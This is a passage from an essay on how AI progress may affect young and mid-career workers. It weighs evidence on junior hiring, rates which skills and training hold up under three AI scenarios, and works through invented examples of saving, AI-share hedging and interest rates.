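The most detailed evidence of a change so far concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

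Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages still grew by about 4% in the most exposed group. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not more departures, and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. This is roughly what the task model predicts if junior staff do more of the work that follows written procedures, while senior staff rely more on judgement learned in practice. Base pay hardly diverged, though the figures exclude bonuses and shares.

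The same researchers give several reasons for doubting that AI caused all of this. The 18-point gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks to 9 points after they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. AI may be replacing what graduates learn at college, or something else may have hurt graduates. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. A national survey for 2022–2024 shows a gap of 2 points, which could be chance, while the payroll data show 13. The two sources do agree closely for professional, information and financial services. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

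The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work, which makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Occupations suited to remote work are largely the same ones that AI can affect (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). When the two are analysed separately, much greater exposure to either one predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they are analysed together, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

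Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to their payroll data, and the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. They also found the pattern in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job advertisements instead of payroll data. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work study measures both remote work and AI use too indirectly to convince him. He isn't persuaded that AI is to blame either, because employers tell him that AI is mainly an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make.

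The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring fits remote work better at the start and AI better later. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't easily explain how it started. Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the gap was still widening in mid-2026, unless firms took years to notice its drawbacks. Deming also suggests that remote work made it easier for AI to take over junior jobs later, by separating them into routine pieces that software could read.

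The cause matters to a 22-year-old choosing a career. If remote work is the main problem, better management could restore many junior jobs whatever happens to AI, but if AI is the main problem, the gap will probably grow as AI improves. She has enough evidence to expect a harder start in office work exposed to AI, but not enough to know how much of the difficulty would go away if AI progress stalled.

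None of this has caused a surge in graduate unemployment. The rate was a little over 5% for American graduates aged 22 to 27 in mid-2026, according to Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), though the gap between them and graduates of all ages seemed to be widening. A New York Fed analysis reported in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) found that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute infers that AI is probably not driving the weak job market.

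However, unemployment can stay low even when many jobs shift from some occupations to others. In the payroll data, growth in jobs less exposed to AI offset most of the losses, so total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now manages a shop is employed, but her training may be worth much less than she expected.

### Wages in each regime

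If AI progress stalls, firms will keep automating tasks that AI can already do. Average wages should rise if they produce more and pass on the gains because of competition. People whose skills are needed for the remaining tasks could benefit for decades, long enough to make even slow training worthwhile. Beginners in occupations exposed to AI may still struggle, because AI would keep doing the routine work they used to do.

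Under steady AI progress, the tasks that limit output keep changing. Average wages can keep rising while one occupation after another goes from growth to decline, and the example of bank tellers suggests that an occupation can grow for long enough to mislead people. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a third of work tasks can be done remotely, and that automating all of them would multiply GDP by two to ten. Wages for the other tasks would probably rise by about as much. If the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, GDP would be multiplied by only 1.5, so the larger figures depend on cheap remote work partly replacing other kinds of work. An electrician would do well in either case, but an accountant would have to move into work that still needed a person.

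Acceleration has the widest range of outcomes. Restrepo's preliminary analysis suggests that much depends on whether computing power or methods for automating work are scarce. If the methods exist but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the work that needs the least computing. Each skill's wage dips at times, but total wages don't fall. If computing power is plentiful but methods are scarce, wages can drop as soon as a new method works. People whose jobs are hardest to automate earn a large premium until those jobs are automated too. They would have little warning before the premium ends, so they would do well to save much of that income.

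## Which skills and training hold up in all three futures?

Automation tends to raise the value of the work it can't yet do, so someone choosing a course has to guess which work that will be by the time she finishes. 80,000 Hours recommends skills that are already valuable and pass at least two of four tests: the skill is hard for AI, is needed to deploy AI, helps produce things people want much more of, or is hard for other people to learn.

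AI systems learn fastest where examples are plentiful or where a computer can check the answer immediately, which is why they improved quickly at translation and mathematics. They have less to learn from when data are scarce, as with physical movement, or when success takes years to judge, as with building a company. Some work may also stay with people whatever AI can do. The law may require a person to answer for a decision, a professional body may control who can practise, and parents may prefer a human nanny.

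A skill doesn't become more valuable just because it's hard for AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a tailor who makes bespoke Neapolitan suits. AI can't easily replace him, but better AI brings him no extra customers, so his pay will probably just keep pace with everyone else's. Someone who designs systems of AI agents and catches their errors has more to do as the agents improve. Demand also matters. People would buy much more health care if it got cheaper, while firms buy only as much licensing paperwork as the law requires. Restaurant work may well grow as people get richer, but newcomers can learn it quickly, which holds down pay.

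An electrician who specialises in data centres passes all four tests. 80,000 Hours reports that electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average, though other features of the state may explain part of the difference.

The organisation adds two more criteria, how many different jobs use a skill and how quickly one can learn it relative to its value. Nearly every employer needs managers, but very few need an expert in early Roman portraiture. The speed criterion seems to conflict with the test that a skill should be hard for others, since if a newcomer can learn something in six weeks, her competitors can too. The best candidates are skills that most people learn slowly but she can learn quickly because of what she already knows. A nurse, for example, can learn to check AI-written medical notes much faster than a programmer can.

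### Eight kinds of skill in three regimes

80,000 Hours designed the tests for a world in which AI keeps improving. The table below rates eight kinds of skill in all three regimes. "Good" means that pay will probably grow faster than average, "fair" that it will roughly keep pace, and "poor" that pay or openings will fall behind. The ratings are judgements based on the tests and the evidence on jobs, and those for acceleration cover only its first few years. A skill counts as robust if it is at least fair in all three regimes, and as a bet if it is good in one and poor in another.

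| Skill | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directing and checking AI work | Good: most firms still have to learn to use existing systems | Good: each person can direct more and better AI | Fair: valuable until AI can direct and check itself | Robust |
| Management and judgement | Good: long, messy work stays with people | Good: small teams get more done | Fair: people keep the decisions that law or custom reserves for them | Robust |
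| Communication and trust | Fair: AI writes routine copy | Good: content is cheap, but trusted people are scarce | Fair: some audiences still want a person | Robust |
| Government work | Fair: institutions change slowly | Fair: fewer research briefs, but voters want human decision-makers | Fair: people still negotiate and decide | Robust, except for routine analysis |
| Complex physical trades | Fair: robots remain limited | Good: robots lag and construction grows | Good until robots arrive in large numbers | Robust for some years |
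| Care and other work where the human is part of the value | Fair: demand is steady | Fair: demand grows, but newcomers limit pay | Fair: probably among the last work left | Robust, though pay may be low |
| Coding and mathematics | Fair: people still specify and check | Poor for routine work, good for specialists who keep adapting | Poor after a possible boom | A bet |
| Routine office work | Poor: present systems already do much of it | Poor: AI takes on longer tasks | Poor: AI takes on nearly all of it | Weak in all three |

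Directing AI work is a robust skill largely because it takes little time or money to learn. In the Super Data Science Podcast episode *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), host Jon Krohn argued that people who help organisations adopt AI would have plenty to do for years. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that an AI able to do everything a remote employee does could also handle the adoption. If he is right, the skill could lose its value suddenly. Someone who spent a few weekends learning it would still have gained more than they put in, but someone who borrowed money for a two-year degree in it might not.

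The table doesn't show that, in work where the human is part of the value, a preference for people protects a job only if customers will pay for it. Most couples would probably prefer a live musician at their wedding, but 80,000 Hours points out that most use a recording because it is so much cheaper. Pay also depends on the employer. British health workers' pay has fallen in real terms over the past decade even though people want more health care, because the government largely sets both pay and staffing.

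Coding is harder to rate because it covers very different jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks that spending a month or two learning to code may be worth more than it used to be, since a designer or founder can now build things that once took a team, but that several years of study may be worth less. For specialists, Todd argued on the Super Data Science Podcast that as AI becomes more useful, making it 1% better becomes worth more, so the engineering that only people can do gains value quickly. He added that AI might automate these engineers' jobs only shortly before everyone else's, in which case they would never have had a good reason to leave. This is a fair argument for people who already have the skill, but a beginner who needs four years to learn it is betting that the work will still exist by then, and that AI companies will still be hiring if progress stalls.

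Routine office work holds up poorly in all three futures, but it isn't necessarily about to vanish. Snorkel AI ranks AI agents on 101 expert-written tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. The top agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has a pass rate of 15.8%. Firms will need people for such work for some time, though perhaps fewer of them, and may see little reason to train beginners.

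The American payroll data support the difference between the rows for judgement and routine work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, gained through practice and mentoring. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. The doubts about what caused their other results apply here too.

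### How earlier advice turned out

Around 2015, 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code. The number of software developers in the United States grew 54%, from about 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024, so 80,000 Hours can reasonably say the advice worked out well for those who took it. It now considers whether to learn to code a much more ambiguous question. Developer employment was flat in 2024 after years of growth, although 80,000 Hours attributed most of that slowdown to higher interest rates and other broad economic conditions. Someone who learned in a year and started work in 2016 had nearly a decade of rising demand, so the advice could be good for her even if it doesn't hold for her whole career, and still be bad for someone who hears it today.

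Forecasts of which skills would be hard to automate have done worse. In a widely cited 2017 paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne named social intelligence and creativity among the hardest. Yet many people now use AI as a therapist, and AI is good at brainstorming and imitating artistic styles. 80,000 Hours cites a finding by economist David Deming that therapy accounts for 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT and creative ideas for 3.9%. These figures show that Frey and Osborne misjudged what AI would be able to do, but not that therapists have lost clients, since some of those users would never have paid for therapy.

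The advice that 80,000 Hours published in June 2025 rested partly on what AI could do at the time. Even in software, AI could complete only tasks that took people about an hour, and it got lost on longer ones. It couldn't reliably get shelves installed in an office, because that requires planning, hiring someone and checking the result. By February 2026, the limit for software tasks was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, though METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Employers usually want a higher success rate, and Todd said in July that the limit at 80% was only about three hours. Even so, anyone who chose a skill in 2025 because AI couldn't do half a day's programming had to reconsider within a year.

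Paid freelance work is a broader test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real projects and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and each project represents about 25 hours of professional work on average. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Eight months later, The Decoder reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* gives a top score of 15.8%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes part of the gain to better supporting software around the models. The best agent still fell short on about five projects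 in six, but that failure rate is falling too quickly to give freelancers much reassurance.

Research is a good example of the long, messy work that, according to the 2025 advice, AI would struggle with most. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then acted as conference reviewers for the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

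The agents did all of the engineering with almost no help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But they failed on judgement. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims early and finished with less than half of their model budget spent.

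In this episode, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. People who hope to earn a living by checking AI's work may therefore already be in a weak position if they can only spot errors. A human expert was still needed to decide which error was fatal and when to abandon the project.

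Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two papers, that the graders knew AI had written the results, and that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. But developers have since released stronger models, and the researchers point out that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could help train better agents, so this gap might close quickly too.

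The 2025 advice got the order roughly right, since AI has improved at well-defined work sooner than at open-ended work. But it has been tested for less than a year and a half, and the 2017 forecast shows that a predicted order can also be wrong. The safest way to use any such list is to choose a next step that brings benefits within a few years, then reassess.

### Should a student become a plumber?

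80,000 Hours says "probably not" to retraining as a plumber. Manual trades could be safer from automation if robots lag behind chatbots, since robots can't learn plumbing from the internet and every house is different. Wages in manual jobs may also grow faster than in many office jobs. But they start lower, and 80,000 Hours thinks plumbing doesn't do well on the other three tests. Todd told Qureshi that a student who could become a consultant should look for office work that is harder for AI, such as jobs that rely heavily on social skills or management. He thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone who was already undecided.

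The starting wage matters more than people expect. In an invented example, an office worker starts at $90,000 a year and her pay falls 3% annually, while a plumber starts at $60,000 and his pay rises 3% annually. The plumber's pay overtakes the office worker's after about seven years, but his total earnings don't catch up until the fifteenth. If AI progress stalled and both wages stayed flat, his total would never catch up.

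If AI progress accelerates, the trade comes out ahead only if robots are slow to arrive. Suppose an office worker earns $90,000 a year for three years and then has to take a job at $30,000, while a plumber earns a steady $60,000. The office worker is $90,000 ahead after three years and loses that lead over the next three, so the plumber comes out ahead only if her work lasts more than six years. 80,000 Hours expects a delay, because factories make robots in the millions and automating all manual work would take about a billion. But Todd also said on the Super Data Science Podcast that converting the world's car factories could yield something like a billion robots a year, judging only by weight, and that car factories switched to aircraft within a few years during the Second World War. He concedes that robots are much more complex than cars. The plumber's work could therefore last six years,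 but she can't count on it.

Todd's argument also assumes that the student can get the office job. If her fallback pays $40,000, the office route starts ahead on average as long as her chance of getting the $90,000 job is above 40%. A strong candidate from a well-known university probably has a chance well above that. A student with average grades may not if junior hiring has dropped in her chosen occupation, and she should also count the fees and the years without pay that an apprentice avoids. Todd gives no pay figures for plumbers in the interview, and local pay could favor either route. In a city with a shortage of tradespeople and few graduate jobs, plumbing could be the better choice in all three futures.

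### How long should training take?

80,000 Hours calls eight years in medical school "a much riskier proposition today". A long course has to make up for the income lost during training as well as its fees. In an invented example, one student trains for two years and then earns $50,000 a year, while another trains for eight and then earns $100,000. If neither pays fees or earns anything while studying, the second student's total earnings catch up with the first's 14 years after both begin. If the longer course also costs $200,000 in fees, catching up takes 18 years.

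Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so someone who shares his forecast and starts medical training in 2026 would have a little under a one-half chance of reaching year 14 before it arrives. The long training could still be worthwhile, because medicine is unusually well protected. Doctors control who can practise, patients want someone to hold responsible, and much of the work is physical. 80,000 Hours expects health workers to spend less time on diagnosis and more on treatment, with pay that holds steady or grows slowly. Surgery therefore looks safer than a speciality that consists mostly of interpreting test results.

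The larger danger for someone training as a doctor may be competition from people with shorter training in the same field. 80,000 Hours suggests that nurses with AI advice could do work that once required a doctor. If so, doctors' pay advantage could shrink under steady progress, long before AI becomes transformative, and nursing would give a student much of the same protection years sooner. Someone who would love being a surgeon and hate being a nurse can still choose medicine, but the work is a better reason than the income, which is less certain than it was for her parents' generation.

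A PhD carries a milder version of the same risk. In many countries, PhD students earn a modest income and can do useful research along the way. The agents' failures of judgement suggest that real expertise still has value, but 80,000 Hours warns that the standard for it will keep rising, so a student should try only if she can reach the front of her field quickly and stay there. It doesn't object to one or two years of training. It also advises most students to finish college, because a degree still makes them much more employable, and usually cautions against dropping out without an offer of paid work.

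### The answer at different ages

A student has decades to use what she learns, but she lacks the tacit knowledge that seems to be keeping its value. She should therefore choose a first job partly for how fast she will learn in it, even if it pays a little less. 80,000 Hours recommends small, growing organisations, because large companies tend to give beginners narrower and more routine work. It also suggests learning to lead by running a side project or managing a contractor. Employers who want experience may take this kind seriously, though it is a poor substitute for working beside someone skilled.

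A student's choice of subject matters less than whether it leads to more than one kind of job. 80,000 Hours cites Deming's research showing that jobs requiring both technical and social skills have grown the most. Those are past trends, but the combination is also useful now, because someone has to find out what a client needs before telling an AI system what to build. A student might study engineering and work in sales during the summers. If she is choosing between an average course that leads to office work and a trade she would enjoy, the trade deserves more serious thought than it did ten years ago.

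A mid-career worker usually has more to lose by starting again than by changing what she does within her field. A bookkeeper who spent a third of her hours entering transactions doesn't need a new profession if her clients still want advice. She could learn to supervise the software that does the entries, and take on more clients and harder cases. These changes could take months, and most of them would still be useful if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A claims clerk whose whole job follows written rules is in a worse position, and may need to move into management, sales or a trade while she still has a salary to support the change.

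On the Super Data Science Podcast, Todd recommends making three plans. Plan A is the best guess, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is what to do if everything goes wrong, such as going back to an old job or moving in with a friend. For a worker with a mortgage, plan Z needs the most detail. If she can't come up with one she could live with, she should choose a safer plan A or one that leaves her better prepared for a setback.

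Someone near retirement has little time to earn back the cost of training. A 60-year-old who plans to work five more years and gives up one of them to retrain would need a 25% raise for the remaining four to break even, before fees. She could take short courses without giving up her pay, and the best of them is probably one on using AI well in her present job. Her prospects of keeping that job may be better than she fears. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that in customer service, where AI can do a lot of the work, employment of older workers stayed fairly stable or kept growing while employment of younger workers fell.

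She should focus on becoming hard to replace for a few years. She may know which customers need careful handling or why an old system works as it does, and she can offer to check AI output or train younger staff. If AI progress accelerates and she loses her job anyway, she is unlikely to have time to build another career, so her fallback should be something she could start immediately, such as part-time work for former clients.

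## What should a person save, own and maintain?

Most people can't spread their risk across several occupations. If AI makes a bookkeeper's career less valuable, she can't exchange it for a share of a nurse's earnings. But she can hedge by choosing savings that do well in the scenarios where her wages would do badly.

Suppose a worker would earn 100 in a plateau, 100 under steady progress and 40 under acceleration. She also has savings of 100, which stay at 100 if she keeps them in cash. In AI shares, meaning shares in companies that earn more as AI improves, they would become 50, 110 or 250. All of these numbers are invented. Her wages and savings together come to:

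| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cash | 200 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 30% AI shares | 185 | 203 | 185 | 185 |
| All AI shares | 150 | 210 | 290 | 150 |

If she puts a fraction *x* of her savings into AI shares, her total is 200 − 50*x* in a plateau and 140 + 150*x* under acceleration. The two totals are equal at *x* = 0.3, which makes the lower of the two as high as possible.

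An AI engineer's wages might instead be 50 if progress stalls, 110 if it continues and 150 if it accelerates, because AI companies would lay people off in the first case and compete for them in the last. Her wages and savings total 150, 210 and 250 if she keeps all her savings in cash, and 100, 220 and 400 if she puts them all in AI shares. Her worst result comes in a stall, and each extra AI share lowers it, so holding only cash gives her the best worst case. AI shares insure the first worker, but they would make the engineer's savings depend on AI as well as her wages, and she may already own some through her employer.

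The first worker's hedge makes sense even if she cares about more than the worst case. If the probabilities are 40% for a plateau, 50% for steady progress and 10% for acceleration, AI shares are worth 100 on average, the same as cash, so buying them only moves money from one regime to another. If each doubling of her total does her the same amount of good, she should still put a little over a quarter of her savings into AI shares, and the engineer should buy none. If the probabilities are instead 20%, 50% and 30%, the shares in this example return 40% on average, and both women should buy a lot of them. Real shares are unlikely to be such a bargain, because investors who believed those probabilities would already have bid up the price.

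A household can also hedge by combining wages that respond differently to AI progress. If the engineer married the first worker, their joint wages would be 150, 210 and 190, which vary proportionally much less than either wage alone. When both members of a couple work for AI companies, their wages tend to rise and fall together.

### How well AI shares work as insurance

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy AI shares for this reason. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls by a quarter. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, and other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs. Because the household is poorer after the jump, it values each extra dollar about 3.2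 times as much as before, given the model's setting for risk aversion. It is therefore willing to pay a high price beforehand for AI shares, whose dividends rise most when it needs the money.

If the annual chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. In an ordinary year, $100 of AI shares pays less than $4 in dividends, while $100 of other shares pays about $7.50. The difference is in effect the insurance premium, and someone who pays it for thirty years without a singularity gives up a good deal of income.

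The insurance covers only part of the loss because people can't buy all the assets they would need to protect themselves. Founders and early investors hold much of the relevant capital privately, and some of the companies that will displace workers don't exist yet. If households could invest in all of these companies, they could fully replace their lost wages, and most of the price gap would disappear.

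The risk of extinction makes the hedge less valuable, because its owners can't benefit if everyone dies. If a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, AI shares cost 20.5 times their dividends instead of 26.5, and their price relative to other shares falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen warns in the preface that one of the paper's three propositions, about whether households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. That mistake doesn't affect the model's share prices. A bigger limitation is that the model assumes AI shares would gain in a singularity, so it isn't evidence that they would. The paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster profit growth may explain part of the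 difference.

The model also helps explain how AI shares could crash in a plateau. If investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 1% to 0.1%, AI shares would fall 61%, from 26.5 times their dividends to 10.4, even if the companies' profits held up. Other shares would fall 26%. Buyers pay partly for protection against acceleration, and they stop paying for it once they no longer expect acceleration.

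For the first worker, the depth of the crash matters less than whether it would also reduce her wages. If AI shares fell to 20 in a plateau instead of 50, her best mix would go from 30% to 26% AI shares, and her worst total from 185 to 179. If the crash caused a recession that cut her plateau wages to 60, her best mix would contain only 10% AI shares. Borrowing to buy more AI shares is also dangerous. If she borrowed 50 and put 150 into them, her total in a plateau would be only 125 after she repaid the loan, even without interest.

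AI shares might also fail to pay off under acceleration, the only scenario she bought them for. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital becomes the new bottleneck once AI no longer needs human thought as an input. Payments for AI services then shrink towards zero relative to what physical capital earns, so a company that sells AI software could do much worse than one that owns machinery. The gains could also go to companies that aren't publicly traded.

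*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes another danger, in which displaced workers spend less, companies' profit margins shrink, and the companies respond by automating more. In the paper's scenario of rapid AI progress, workers' share of income falls by 20–40%. The economist Basil Halperin doubts stories of this kind. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he responded to a similar story in a widely read essay by arguing that the income from production has to go to someone, and somebody has to spend it. He is probably right that spending wouldn't vanish, but it could still move away from what a particular company sells.

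If the first worker's AI shares became worthless under acceleration, her 30% hedge would leave her with 110, compared with 140 if she had kept everything in cash. Spreading the hedge over chip makers, power companies and ordinary industrial firms makes that outcome less likely. A broad share fund already provides part of the hedge, since even the S&P 500 depends substantially on AI. A worker whose pension is in such a fund may therefore already own much of the hedge she needs.

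### What should happen to interest rates

Interest rates affect anyone with a mortgage, a pension or a bond, and some economists also treat them as a forecast of AI progress. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected either very rapid growth or extinction, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise sharply. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have even less. Savings become scarce, so borrowers have to pay more for them. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

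*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, which includes the risk of dying, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and his co-authors found that real interest rates were higher when people expected faster growth. Their data cover ordinary rates of growth. No country has grown at 30% a year for long, so applying the finding to growth that fast is extrapolation.

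In the Mercatus Center interview, recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in more than 20 years but within historical norms. He concludes that markets don't expect growth of 30% in the next couple of decades with much confidence, though he says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%. He thinks a boom like that of the late 1990s is entirely plausible. Markets may not have priced in even that, since Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, uses the experience of the 1990s to judge that real rates are lower than a sustained rise in productivity growth would justify.

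An earlier post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong. Someone who is sure that markets are wrong could profit by avoiding long bonds. For example, if the real rate rises from 2.75% to 5.75%, a 30-year inflation-linked bond that pays everything at the end loses 58% of its value.

But there are several reasons to doubt that rates would rise. One is in the theory itself. People save more when the future is uncertain, and if growth varies widely around its average, the rule becomes:

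*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* − Var/(2*σ*²)

where Var is the variance of growth. With expected growth of 10% and the same values of *ρ* and *σ* as before, the rate would be 11% if growth were certain. If its standard deviation were 40 percentage points, the rate would be 3%, close to the one Halperin quoted. So a normal interest rate could hide a belief that growth will be extraordinary, provided that investors are also extraordinarily unsure of it.

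Extra consumption may also be worth more than the rule assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and his co-authors acknowledge that people might keep saving to buy new goods they badly want, if growth keeps bringing them. Interest rates would then respond to extinction risk but not to expected growth.

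A further objection is that interest rates depend on who gets the gains. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The households that set the price of safe bonds may own few shares and expect their wages to fall, so they save more even as the economy booms. The average extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, which would benefit anyone who already owned some.

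Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, so households race to accumulate wealth and interest rates rise beforehand. According to the newsletter publisher Blockworks, he says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", but that range is too wide to help someone choose a bond.

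The market data don't fit the simple theory either. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Thirty releases is a small sample, but the direction of the result didn't change when the researchers dropped any one, two or three of them or controlled for other economic news.

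Investors' reasoning is less clear. In a simple model, each release would have cut either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The researchers find these effects surprisingly large and discuss alternatives, including Maresca's. Rich households may save much of what they gain from AI, or faster growth may make government debt look safer. The researchers can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The releases had little lasting effect on the S&P 500 or on shares of the chip maker NVIDIA, so they are a weak test of whether AI shares work as a hedge.

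Because long-term rates could go either way, a large bet on them is hard to justify. Someone who needs a fixed sum in ten years can buy an inflation-linked bond that matures then and ignore its price in the meantime. A fixed-rate mortgage slightly favors the borrower where refinancing is cheap, since the borrower gains if rates rise and can refinance if they fall. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, suggests long-term fixed-rate debt may pay off in an AI boom. That is an opinion about rates and asset prices, and it assumes the borrower can keep up the payments. The first worker, whose wages fall to 40 under acceleration, should borrow only what she could repay from those wages and her savings.

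### Save more, or save less?

Todd also recommends building substantial savings as a buffer, because he expects human wages to collapse eventually. Other people who expect powerful AI soon would rather spend their money now. They argue that AI will either make everyone so rich that today's savings hardly matter or leave nobody alive to spend them.

Both sides are giving opinions, but a little algebra shows where they disagree. Suppose a saved dollar is worth exactly as much to someone as a dollar spent today if AI progress doesn't accelerate. Let *a* be the probability of acceleration, and let *c* be the probability of the part of it in which people have to live on what they own. A saved dollar is worth *m* there, and nothing in the rest of acceleration, where she is either dead or provided for. Its average value is then

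(1 − *a*) + *c* × *m*

She should save more than usual if this is above 1, which means that *m* has to be larger than *a*/*c*.

If acceleration has a probability of 30% and a third of that is the bad case for workers, the bad case has a probability of 10% and *m* has to be above 3. Suppose her standard of living would fall to 40% of normal, and each doubling of it does her the same amount of good. A dollar in cash would then be worth 2.5 times as much to her as it is now, which isn't enough to justify extra saving. If she held AI shares that had grown 2.5-fold, the first few dollars she saved would be worth 6.25 times as much, which is enough. So the right amount to save depends partly on how she would invest it. It depends even more on *c*. If the bad case had a probability of only 4%, *m* would have to be above 7.5, and even AI shares wouldn't justify saving extra.

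One rule of thumb is to scale retirement saving down by the probability that transformative AI arrives before retirement. This amounts to setting *c* at zero, which seems overconfident. Governments may well share the gains. In one extreme case in Chen's paper, the economy grows tenfold, but the typical household's consumption halves if nobody helps it. With a 30% tax on AI owners, the household consumes 3.5 times as much as before, even if over a quarter of the money is wasted. But this only shows that a government could afford to be generous. Halperin hopes that institutions would distribute some of the gains, but says he doesn't have a clear picture of how.

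Saving too much tends to be easier to correct than saving too little. Someone who saves too much can usually spend the money later, though she can't visit Italy with a parent who has died. Someone who saves too little and then loses her wages may have no way to catch up. The case for saving at least the normal amount is therefore stronger than the average value of saving suggests, particularly if she can reach the money before retirement. If an employer matches her contributions dollar for dollar, her money doubles, which outweighs most worries about AI. A 60-year-old has the weakest reason to cut back, because she will need her savings within a few years however AI progresses.

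A younger worker may also get a good chance to save later, because in some of the wage models pay rises steeply for years before it falls. She would do better to plan on saving most of any such raise than to count on getting one.

### Will anyone honour the claim?

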